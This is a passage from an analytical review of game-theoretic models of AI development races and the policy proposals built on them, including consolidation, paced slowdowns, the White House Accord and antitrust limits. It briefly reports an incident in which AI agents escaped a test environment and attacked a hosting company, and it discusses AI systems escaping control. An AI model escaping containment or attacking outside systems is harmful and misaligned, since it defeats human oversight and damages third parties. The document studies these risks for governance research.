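With three laboratories, business stealing accounts for 94% of the difference between the racing hurdle and the joint hurdle. This figure is close to an assumption, because Gan fits the contest to explain whatever discounting and ignored hazard do not. Those two explain only 0.75 percentage points of the value of a month at a 50% research share, which is 8.3%.

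He therefore calculates how the probability of catastrophe would change if only one of the two forces disappeared. If the prize went to a randomly chosen laboratory regardless of speed, research would fall to 0.33% and the probability of catastrophe to 12%, closing 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If instead each laboratory counted all the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, research would fall to 3.1% and the probability to 33%. Removing the contest after that would close only another 39% of the original gap.

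Either change alone achieves most of the reduction because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of its hazard gives the prize three times as much weight relative to the danger. The percentage of the danger that comes from competition for the prize therefore depends on which change is made first. Gan averages the results from the two orders and gets 65%.

The contest matters less if the danger is smaller. With a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, Gan refits the model so that three laboratories again choose a 50% research share. A common rule would lower that share to 0.72% and the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%. Removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap between the two outcomes, and removing it second closes 20%. The average is 44%, so the hazard that laboratories impose on one another explains slightly more of the racing here than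 the prize does.

If the probability of disaster at full speed is below about 11.8%, the prize cannot explain why laboratories put half of their computing power into research. They would put in more than half even without a contest, because the danger is too small for each of them to accept a delay. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%. Those estimates do not assume a rapid takeoff, so they are not directly comparable with his input, but applying them to his scenario would rule out the prize as the explanation.

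Similarly, no value of κ makes 50% an equilibrium if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed. With κ kept at 0.075 and a takeoff period of 12 months, the laboratories choose the maximum of 95%, so the lack of a 50% equilibrium does not mean that they would race less.

### One careful laboratory and shared findings

In Gan's model, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than the common rule. The table shows what happens when one of three laboratories limits its research and the other two choose their best response.

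| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three adopted the same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (50%) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals do slow down, as they do in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' account, but they would not always do so. Gan shows that when one laboratory holds back slightly, its rivals slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With three laboratories the threshold is 3, which is exactly the ratio he assumes, so slight restraint has no effect on the rivals. With four it would be 8. An industry with more laboratories would therefore need a larger prize, relative to what the losers keep, before one laboratory's caution made the others more cautious.

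A promise by all three to follow the common rule would not hold by itself either. At that pace, a laboratory would need a reduction of 8.3% a month to accept further delay but gets only 0.25%, so each would speed up again if it could, which is a reason to doubt voluntary limits on speed. Agreements about safety controls alone, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, do not change the incentive to speed up.

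In Gan's model, independent laboratories would choose the joint pace without any rule if they published all their capability findings immediately. They would then share one frontier, so none could get ahead. Each laboratory's research would bring forward the end of the takeoff period and raise the hazard for all of them in the same proportion. Each would stop where V = r, and their average research share would be 0.06%.

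Gan's laboratories have nothing left to compete over, whereas the partners in Grossman and Shapiro's joint venture still had a final stage to compete in. Any exception to sharing brings the contest back, because delaying publication gives the publisher a head start and secret research lets a laboratory get ahead. The model also leaves out the drawbacks of sharing, such as helping foreign rivals and making dangerous capabilities available to people who would misuse them. The result is therefore better read as showing that private leads drive the race than as a case for releasing today's AI models.

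### What stays fixed when a laboratory disappears

Gan's result for two laboratories seems to agree with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' case for consolidation, but the two models treat consolidation differently. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms. In Gan's model, each laboratory has its own computing power, so closing one removes its resources. His main case also assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of laboratories. When one of three laboratories closes, each of the remaining two therefore becomes responsible for half of that hazard instead of a third.

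This second assumption suits dangers that laboratories have in common, but it is less natural when each laboratory's system could escape control independently. Gan therefore also considers a fixed hazard per laboratory. The condition then becomes

V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB)

The hazard that laboratories ignore no longer grows with their number. Business stealing is strongest with three laboratories. With more than three, each has a smaller chance of winning, and a month's lead raises that chance by less.

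The table compares the two assumptions and adds a third case, in which the computing power of three laboratories is divided equally among however many laboratories there are. The first column of figures is Gan's, except in the single-laboratory case, where the laboratory follows the common rule because it has no rivals. The other figures follow from his equations.

| Laboratories | Total hazard fixed: research share, probability of catastrophe | Hazard per laboratory fixed | Total hazard and total computing power fixed |
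|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06%, 6% | 0.33%, 4% | 0.02%, 6% |
| 2 | 11%, 53% | 34%, 56% | 7%, 53% |
| 3 | 50%, 75% | 50%, 75% | 50%, 75% |
| 4 | 95%, 81% | 44%, 83% | 95%, 79% |
| 5 | 95%, 81% | 34%, 87% | 95%, 76% |

When the hazard per laboratory is fixed, each laboratory does less research after a fourth or fifth enters. Total risk still rises, because the risk from another laboratory outweighs the effect of slower research. In Gan's calibrated cases, total risk rises with each laboratory added, from one to five, but he did not prove that it always would.

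Under the second assumption, closing one of three laboratories leads the other two to reduce research from 50% to 34%, rather than to 11% as under the first. They respond almost the same way when the third laboratory stays open but nearly stops its research, because they bear the same share of the hazard in both cases. The probability of catastrophe is similar under either assumption, at 53% or 56%. But under the first, the whole improvement comes from slower research, while under the second, a large part comes from having one fewer dangerous system. A merger that kept all three research programmes running would not bring that part of the benefit.

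The last column is closest to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' fixed pool. When two laboratories take over the computing power of three, they put a smaller share of it into research and move at exactly the same speed as two smaller laboratories. The extra computing power does not make them safer, because safety learning in Gan's model depends on the percentage of computing power a laboratory spends on safety, not the amount. The case for giving more resources to fewer firms therefore depends on whether larger safety budgets produce safer systems, as did Jensen and colleagues' results.

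In Gan's model, dividing the same computing power among more laboratories also stops increasing the risk at some point. Each laboratory devotes the maximum share to research whether there are four or five, but with five, each has less computing power and develops more slowly, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 79% to 76%. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, fragmentation moves more of the pool to speed, but Gan's laboratories have already moved as much as they can when there are four.

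In all three versions, the largest difference is between having two laboratories and having one. The probability of catastrophe stays above 50% with two racing laboratories but falls to 6% or less with a single decision-maker. That decision-maker is idealised, since it faces no foreign competitor, can wait almost six years, and knows how dangerous its own systems are.

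## When to deploy or pause under competition and under joint control

A developer with a working AI system has to decide when to release it. Waiting gives it time to find faults, but may also let a rival take the market. The models in this section compare how long competitors wait with how long a joint owner would. In most of them, greater danger makes competitors more careful, but in one, the size of the danger doesn't affect who deploys first.

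### Releasing a system that may be unsafe

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that have each developed an AI system and can release it in either of two periods. A firm that is the only seller of a safe system earns 1 per period. An unsafe system causes a disaster in the period it is released, and the firm that released it pays for part of the harm and withdraws the system. Early release is therefore an experiment that shows for certain whether the system is safe.

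A firm that waits can test its system privately. The test never flags a safe system as unsafe, but it misses some unsafe ones. The firm can also watch what happens to a rival that has already released its system. AI firms build on similar methods, so a rival's accident suggests that the waiting firm's system may be unsafe too.

If both firms sell safe systems, they split the market equally unless one started earlier. The earlier firm then keeps a share k of more than half. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage partly to data from users and the cost of switching suppliers.

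The calculation is simplest when the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe. Let u be the chance that they are unsafe and b the chance that a test detects this. The table uses k = 0.8 and a disaster liability of 1, and weights both periods equally.

| Own choice, rival's choice | Expected payoff | u = 57%, b = 90% | u = 63%, b = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release, release | (1 − u) − u/2 | 0.145 | 0.055 |
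| Wait, wait | [(1 − u) − u(1 − b²)]/2 | 0.161 | 0.047 |
| Release, wait | (1 + k)(1 − u) − u | 0.204 | 0.036 |
| Wait, release | (1 − k)(1 − u) | 0.086 | 0.074 |

The term 1 − b² is the chance that at least one of the two tests misses the fault, in which case at least one firm releases an unsafe system in the second period.

With the 90% test, each firm earns more by releasing early, whatever its rival does. It earns 0.204 instead of 0.161 if the rival waits, and 0.145 instead of 0.086 if the rival releases. Both therefore release and earn 0.145 each, an outcome Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom. Under the joint-profit benchmark, both would wait and earn 0.161 each.

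With the 75% test and the higher risk, the firms make the opposite mistake and neither releases. Each prefers to wait whatever the other does, because a rival's release would show at no cost whether its own system is safe. Their combined payoff is 0.094, instead of the 0.110 they would get from an early release.

### How the mistake changes with the risk

With the 90% test, a joint owner would release early only if the chance of an unsafe system were below 55%. Competing firms both release early if that chance is up to 59%, and both wait if it is above 61.5%. Between 59% and 61.5%, each releases if it expects the other to and waits if it expects the other to wait, so the fear of missing out can start a race that neither wants.

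Choi and colleagues also let the quality of the test and the similarity of the two systems vary. If k is 0.8 and the liability is still 1, the results depend on the chance that a system is unsafe:

- Below 50%, an early release is profitable on average, and both competitors and a joint owner release at once.
- Between 50% and about 62%, competitors may release too early.
- Between about 62% and 73%, they may hold back too much.
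- Above 73%, nobody releases early under either arrangement.

A larger first-mover advantage raises the 62% limit, but never above 67%. These ranges assume that when there are two equilibria, firms settle on the one that is better for both. If they do not, premature release is possible over a wider range.

Similar systems also make premature release more likely. Suppose the test is perfect, the chance of an unsafe system is 54% and k is still 0.8. A firm that releases early then loses 0.08 on average in the first period. Its head start is worth 0.063 if the two risks are independent and 0.138 if they are identical. A head start is valuable only if the rival's system is also safe and comes to market later, and a firm with a safe system is more likely to face such a rival if the systems are alike.

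Firms can hold back too much even when their risks are unrelated. If a rival releases early and its system fails, the rival leaves the market, and the firm that waited may face no competition in the second period.

The joint-profit benchmark involves less coordination than a merger, because the firms coordinate their first-period decisions but keep their test results private. A merged company would presumably combine the results and release later only if neither test had found a fault. With the 75% test, waiting would then be worth 0.33 to the merged company and releasing immediately would be worth 0.11, so it would wait, as the competitors do. The finding that competitors hold back too much therefore does not necessarily apply to a full merger.

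### When joint control also serves society

A joint owner maximises profit, which leaves out buyers' gains and any harm it does not pay for. Let D be the total harm from a disaster and C the buyers' benefit from a safe system, both measured against a profit of 1. Choi and colleagues show that a monopolist chooses the socially best release date if its liability is

D/(1 + C)

If buyers gain twice as much as the firm, the firm receives a third of the total benefit and should bear a third of the harm. If it bears less, it may release too early even without a rival.

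The same formula aligns joint profit with social welfare when there are two firms. In the example with the 75% test, the liability of 1 is correct if D/(1 + C) equals 1. If the harm were 5% greater and the liability stayed the same, society would be better off if both firms waited. Competitors that waited would then be making the right choice for society, even though deploying would have raised their joint profit.

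Choi and colleagues find that nobody should release early if the possible disaster is very large and the two periods have similar weight. Joint control removes the pressure to release before a rival, but without enough liability, the joint owner may still release too soon.

### Slowing down while safety catches up

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust how fast they develop their technology, at a speed between zero and one, instead of choosing one release date. Each firm sees the other's progress. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' maximum.

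There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Development costs nothing, so danger is the only reason to slow down.

A firm's profit per year is

e^(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability and B its rival's, and α is larger than β. Suppose that development at full speed raises a firm's profit by 20% a year, that a rival at full speed lowers it by 10% a year, and that safety advances at half the firms' maximum speed. A firm that slows to the pace of safety then gives up 10 percentage points of growth. If its rival slows too, it gets 5 of them back.

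These two costs determine the equilibria when the disaster rate is the same at every point above the threshold:

| Disaster rate above the threshold | Both always race | Both keep pace with safety |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |
| 5% to 10% a year | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 10% a year | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |

In general, the limits are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Faster safety progress lowers both. If safety advanced at 80% of the firms' maximum speed, the limits would be 2% and 4%.

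In the middle range, both firms prefer the slower pace but may end up racing anyway. At a disaster rate of 7.5% and a discount rate of 25%, keeping pace with safety is worth 5.0 times current yearly profit to each firm, while racing is worth 4.4 times. But a firm whose rival always races would lose 10 percentage points of growth by slowing down, and would avoid only a 7.5% risk of disaster.

Firms can sustain the slower pace by threatening to race forever if either speeds up. They can also sustain it without this threat if a firm that gets ahead slows down until its rival catches up, and both then follow the threshold.

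Even a high disaster rate does not stop a race when safety is too far behind. At a rate of 12%, two equally advanced firms in the example would pause if safety could catch up within about 2.2 years. If it would take longer, they would keep racing, because during a long pause they would give up too much growth and still be exposed to the risks of their existing systems.

### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Until a capability is deployed, the rival can't see it, and it earns no profits and creates no danger. A firm that starts racing can therefore build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

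At a disaster rate of 7.5%, the firms in the example can sustain the slower pace if the lag is at most 3.3 years. At 5.5%, the limit is about six months. At 10% or higher, they can sustain it with any lag, because even a firm with a secret lead would lose more from the danger than it gained.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten the lag. This would help most when the danger is only moderately above the lower limit. It would not help below that limit, where firms would rather race than slow down together.

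### What a single owner would do

Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula can be used to compare their firms with a single owner, though they do not make this comparison themselves. A single owner could stop one laboratory and keep the other racing. The leading laboratory's profit would then grow by the full 20% a year, since no rival's progress would slow that growth.

At a disaster rate of 7.5%, this plan is worth 10.35 times one laboratory's current yearly profit. Keeping both laboratories at the safety threshold is worth 10.0, and no plan that avoids all danger is worth more than 10.30. The owner would therefore take a risk that two independent firms could have agreed to avoid.

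The difference is small and depends on profit growing exponentially with capability, without limit. An owner that gave substantial weight to harm to other people would choose the safe plan. But the example shows that joint control is not always more cautious than competition when the owner can decide which laboratory to develop.

Cooperation between independent firms can also increase danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that if profits grow fast enough, two firms in the middle range can both earn more by taking turns racing above the threshold than by staying at it.

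### When the size of the disaster cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker conclusion by comparing what a player gets from deploying AGI before its rival with what it gets from deploying second. Let q be the probability that the system is safe, V its value, S the share of that value that goes to the loser, I the cost of deployment and D each player's loss in a disaster. The payoffs are

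- first: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I
- second: SqV − (1 − q)D

The expected disaster loss, (1 − q)D, cancels out, so a player prefers to be first whenever (1 − 2S)qV is greater than I.

Suppose q is 80%, I is 10, D is 100 and the loser gets nothing. Being first is better than being second once V exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff for the deployer only if V exceeds 37.5. The two players' combined expected payoff is positive only if V exceeds 62.5, because both suffer the disaster. If D were 1,000, the last two thresholds would rise to 262.5 and 512.5, while the first would stay at 12.5. The paper calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region" because rivals deploy there even though they expect to lose from doing so.

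This comparison leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. If V is 25, the first player expects to lose 10 and the second to lose 20, but both would lose nothing if neither deployed. A player that trusted its rival to hold back would have no reason to deploy. The paper assumes the race is already under way and the rival will keep accelerating. The result therefore applies to players who have stopped expecting restraint, and it doesn't show that restraint is impossible.

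A larger disaster can even speed up deployment if each player thinks its own system is safer. If a player believes its system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%, deploying first also appears to reduce the expected disaster loss by 10. In the example, this cancels the cost of deployment, so the player would deploy a system of any positive value.

The disaster again affects when rivals deploy if the player that deploys an unsafe system pays an extra penalty. The penalty would have to be 2D to make rivals wait as long as is best for their joint payoff, and no company or state could pay that if D were a global catastrophe. In the example, giving the loser 40% of the value would have the same effect, because being first would be worth much less.

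### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that fear of disaster can lead rival states to pause. In their model, two states each choose once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, a figure Roussel and colleagues base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses is completely safe but less likely to win.

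Winning without a disaster is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A disaster costs each state C. In the main version of the model, a state that pauses has an 18% chance of beating an equally capable state that races.

| Two equally capable states | Both pausing is stable if C is above | Both racing is stable if C is below |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
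| Loser keeps 30% of the value | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, luck matters twice as much | 0.8 | 2.2 |

When C is between the two figures in the same row, the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. This resembles the middle range in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A joint decision-maker would always pause, because the model gives no value to finishing sooner.

A lead has mixed effects. Suppose the winner takes everything and one state would win 88% of the time if both chose the same policy. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but the weaker state races, hoping to overtake it. Above 3.6, both pause, whereas equal states would pause without having to trust each other only once C reached 8.9.

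In Roussel and colleagues' formula, the parameter for luck measures how much capability and cutting corners affect which state wins, much like decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Roussel and colleagues interpret the parameter as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formula one of the states always wins.

The word "pause" is also misleading, because if both states pause, one of them still builds a safe superintelligence. A lasting moratorium would give up that benefit. If states valued a world without superintelligence no more than losing safely, C would have to exceed 5.7, instead of 1.6, for mutual pausing to be stable. If they valued it at 0.5, halfway between winning and losing, C would have to exceed 2.3.

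Roussel and colleagues cite polls, expert statements and new government safety institutes as signs that states increasingly fear losing control of AI. This evidence shows growing concern, but it does not show how governments weigh a disaster against winning the race.

### Why the models disagree

Who pays for a disaster strongly affects whether firms release early. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that waits pays nothing for its rival's accident. If the two firms instead split every loss equally, whichever of them caused it, a firm would have little reason to wait while its rival experiments. With the 90% test, the gain from releasing while the rival waits would rise from 0.04 to 0.33, although the combined payoffs would not change. With the 75% test, both firms would release early instead of both waiting.

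Even when both states would share the loss from a disaster, restraint can be worthwhile if it reduces the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pausing state may still win and prevent the disaster its rival would have risked. If it had no chance of winning against a racing rival, then for equal states in a winner-takes-all race, pausing against that rival would be worth −0.15C and racing 0.425 − 0.15C. The expected loss from disaster would be the same either way, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, so a state that expected its rival to race would always race too. Both pausing would still be stable if C exceeded 2.3, because two states that trust each other can avoid the danger altogether.

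Choi and colleagues also assume that withdrawing an unsafe system prevents any further harm, and that a rival that waited can still use what the accident revealed. Their argument that competitors may release too late therefore applies better to serious but survivable accidents than to a catastrophe that allows no recovery.

The models also differ on whether rivals should see each other's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, visibility helps because a firm that speeds up gains only a small lead before its rival responds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that monitoring calms a race early on but can make the end more dangerous, because a player that sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own. A threat to respond later deters a rival only if the rival's next step will not decide the race.

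## How the results are used in arguments about AI policy

If rivalry makes AI developers careless, one remedy is to have fewer rivals, and another is to keep them separate but slow them all down. A third, which six companies accepted in September 2026, adds outside safety checks without limiting how fast they work. Each proposal depends on assumptions that are explicit in the models, and critics reject several of these assumptions, including that AI development is a race.

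### Joining the leading project

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. The promise would typically apply once the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The company feared that a race late in AGI's development would leave no time for adequate safety precautions. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles no longer included the promise. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by the promise.

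The promise to give way assumes that developers can tell who is ahead. In a memoryless race nobody is ever ahead, so the promise could never apply. Grossman and Shapiro's two-stage race fits better. Their intermediate patent, which sped up the first stage and slowed the last, works much like a promise by every developer to give way. Such a promise could speed up the early part of the race and slow the late part, which may be worthwhile if the danger comes late. In Gan's main case, three-quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the capability scale, which takes up only about the last three months of a race at full speed.

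OpenAI's promise to stop competing with another project applies only if that project is value-aligned, which limits what the promise can achieve. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that would not mind a rival's success already have little reason to cut back on safety. OpenAI would therefore give way only to the rivals it had least reason to race, and would keep racing those it distrusted.

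A government could combine its country's developers in one national project, but this would still leave a race if another country did the same. Suppose there are four equally capable laboratories, three domestic and one foreign. In Gan's main case, merging the three domestic laboratories would lower the probability of catastrophe from 81% to 53%, and merging all four into one international project would lower it to 6%.

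National projects might be more hostile to each other than companies are. In one version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from five teams to two lowers the risk from 44% to 19% if enmity stays at 0.5, but only to 33% if enmity rises to 1. The argument for pooling is therefore strongest for an international project, though that is also the hardest kind to negotiate.

### Slowing down together

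Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed a different remedy on 12 September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the three steps of his plan. First, outside evaluators would get permanent, employee-like access to each company. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

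Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In Gan's main case, a one-year delay under a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, and by the same equations a two-year delay would lower it to about 25%. These figures assume that safety knowledge keeps growing during the delay, and the 75% starting point is much higher than many researchers expect.

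Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both endorsed the essay. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, however, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would remove the danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a capability does no harm until a firm deploys it, but not in Gan's model, where training a stronger system is itself dangerous.

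A recent incident supports Gan's assumption. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that most of the agents ran an internal research model. That model was harmful even though it was withheld from customers. Musk's version would also let companies build up hidden leads, which make restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

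In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for a law. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because developers' choices change the risk. He also defends Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier while showing rivals that careful practices benefit a company. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, other companies become more interested in it.

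This argument denies that safety always makes a developer lose its position in the race. Suppose a team recovers half of what it loses by being careful, because it attracts better staff and more customers. In Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two teams, every safety level below the maximum would double, or reach complete safety. But the blogger thezvi objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic's racing also induces others to race, and that it could set a good example from second place. Whether the strategy lowers the risk depends on whether Anthropic's example influences others more than its racing does, and Amodei's recruiting story is evidence only about the example.

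### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
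- an internal team that checks these controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

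According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed on 3 December to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees review compliance by then.

Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race because it leaves each laboratory free to choose how much computing power goes into research, so a head start is worth as much as before. The audits could still make development safer, but the laboratories would offset part of that gain by going faster. If safety research became 25% more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% with no change in pace, but only to 66% once the laboratories sped up in response.

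The answer is more hopeful in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where faster safety progress lets firms be careful without giving up much growth. In the earlier example, if safety advanced at 80% of the firms' maximum speed instead of half, the race could end without any limit on speed, even if the disaster rate were, say, 6% a year.

Gan's conclusion about incentives is therefore less general than his conclusion about the Accord's text, which plainly sets no speed limit. His model also doesn't cover how well the audits will work. An audit that kept a company from training its next model until it had fixed a fault would limit speed in practice, but the Accord sets no penalty for training the model anyway. It also doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so rivals may learn nothing about each other's progress.

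### What competition law allows

A joint slowdown requires rivals to agree on how fast they develop their products. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that US courts could treat such an agreement as a restriction of output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Existing protections for joint research only partly cover such an agreement. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

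Enforcers have reacted coolly to the request for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thinks these companies plan to keep out new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern.

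Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy statement lets companies share technical information about cyber threats, but does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. In the race models, a common speed limit removes business stealing, but sharing safety information does not. The cooperation that most clearly complies with the law therefore does the least to slow a race. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

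The two sides disagree about whether slower research is a harm or a benefit. In Dow/DuPont, the European Commission treated the loss of rivalry between laboratories as harm to customers. In the AI race models, less rivalry is a benefit because faster development endangers everyone. A regulator has to decide how large that danger is before it can judge whether a loss of rivalry is harmful.

Ferguson's suspicion has some support in the models too. Suppose one of two laboratories would finish three months before the other at full speed. Gan's contest formula, with his main value for how much a head start matters, gives the leader a 56% chance of winning the prize. If a rule halved the pace of both laboratories, the lead would grow to six months and the leader's chance would rise to 61%. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company was winning when he called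 for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

A slowdown doesn't have to protect the leader, because a limit that applied only above a certain level of capability would let competitors catch up. If a legislature set the limit, companies would not need to agree on it among themselves, and smaller developers could take part in the debate. Gan adds that a rule on research need not involve prices. It would move computing power from research to serving customers, although his model does not include prices and so cannot show that customers would gain.

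### Concentrated power and common failures

Altman argued in 2026 against concentrating AGI in one place. He wrote that it has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the answer is to share the technology so that nobody holds the ring. The AI race models omit this danger because they treat a single owner as safe if its system does not cause an accident, whatever the owner then does with it.

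The danger of abuse of power can reverse the case for consolidation. Suppose such abuse is as bad as a catastrophe and happens only under a single decision-maker. In Gan's main case, replacing two laboratories with one would be worthwhile if the chance of abuse were below 50%. In the example for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where a single firm lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 27.6% to 16.7%, the chance of abuse would have to be below about 13%.

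Supporters of a joint project can reply that a race may concentrate power anyway. If the first developer to build AGI gains lasting control, competition only affects who gets it, and favours whoever took the most risk. Governments could at least agree on a joint project's voting rules and outside checks before it succeeded. This reply is persuasive only if the winner takes everything. If several developers would share the market afterwards, keeping them separate disperses power. But losing the race would then also matter less, so the developers would have less reason to race and consolidation would achieve less.

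A single project could also fail in a way that nobody outside it could correct. Suppose each of two independent developers has a 20% chance of building a dangerous system. If one dangerous system is enough for a catastrophe, the risk is 36%, and shutting down one developer lowers it to 20%. If a safe system can contain a dangerous one, a catastrophe happens only when both developers build dangerous systems, so the risk is 4%, and shutting down one developer raises it to 20%.

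Most AI race models make the first assumption, which fits a disaster that leaves no time to respond. The second fits faults that other developers can detect and repair. Developers that use similar methods also tend to fail together, which weakens the protection a second developer offers. A joint project could keep some of this protection if it ran separate teams that used different methods and could challenge each other's results.

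### Prices and the cost of delay

The AI race models also leave out most of what customers gain. In Goettler and Gordon's processor model and in many merger models, less competition raises prices even when research increases. This is a strong reason to prefer a common limit on development speed to a merger, because separate companies could still compete for customers with the systems they already have.

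Either policy delays new products. Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Whether a delay is worth such losses depends on how much danger it removes. In Gan's main case, a one-year delay raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to 53%, so it would be worthwhile even if it eliminated half of all the later benefits. If the delay instead lowered the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, it would be worthwhile only if it eliminated less than about 5% of them. This comparison counts the harm of a catastrophe only as lost benefits. Counting the deaths separately would justify a longer delay.

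### Rivals abroad

A domestic merger or speed limit doesn't bind foreign developers. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei does not want China to overtake the United States and its allies because of a slowdown, and he supports restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger protection against the theft and copying of models.

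In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is further ahead can take more safety precautions without losing its lead, so restrictions that widen the lead could give it room to slow down. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to make Western companies lose their lead. The objection that they would lose it is much stronger if the gap is small. In Gan's model of three laboratories, if only one adopts the pace of the common rule, the reduction in risk is just 27% of what it would be if the rule bound all three.

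The objection depends on foreign developers making progress independently. If they learn mainly by copying the leader, they will have less to copy when the leader slows down.

### Whether there is a race at all

Writing about the United States and China in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI development has no finish line, that knowledge leaks quickly and that being first brings little lasting advantage. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to use a new method of extended reasoning. OpenAI said little about how o1 worked, but the release showed that the method was effective, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Customers can also switch easily between AI products. Arbel and Tokson add that calling this competition a race may create one, because each side treats the other's investment as a threat.

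They deny three assumptions of the basic race model: that a single discovery ends the contest, that research stays private, and that the prize goes mainly to the first to succeed. But rivals can race even when no single discovery ends the contest. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms develop their technology indefinitely and still race when the danger is low, because each gains from being ahead at any given time.

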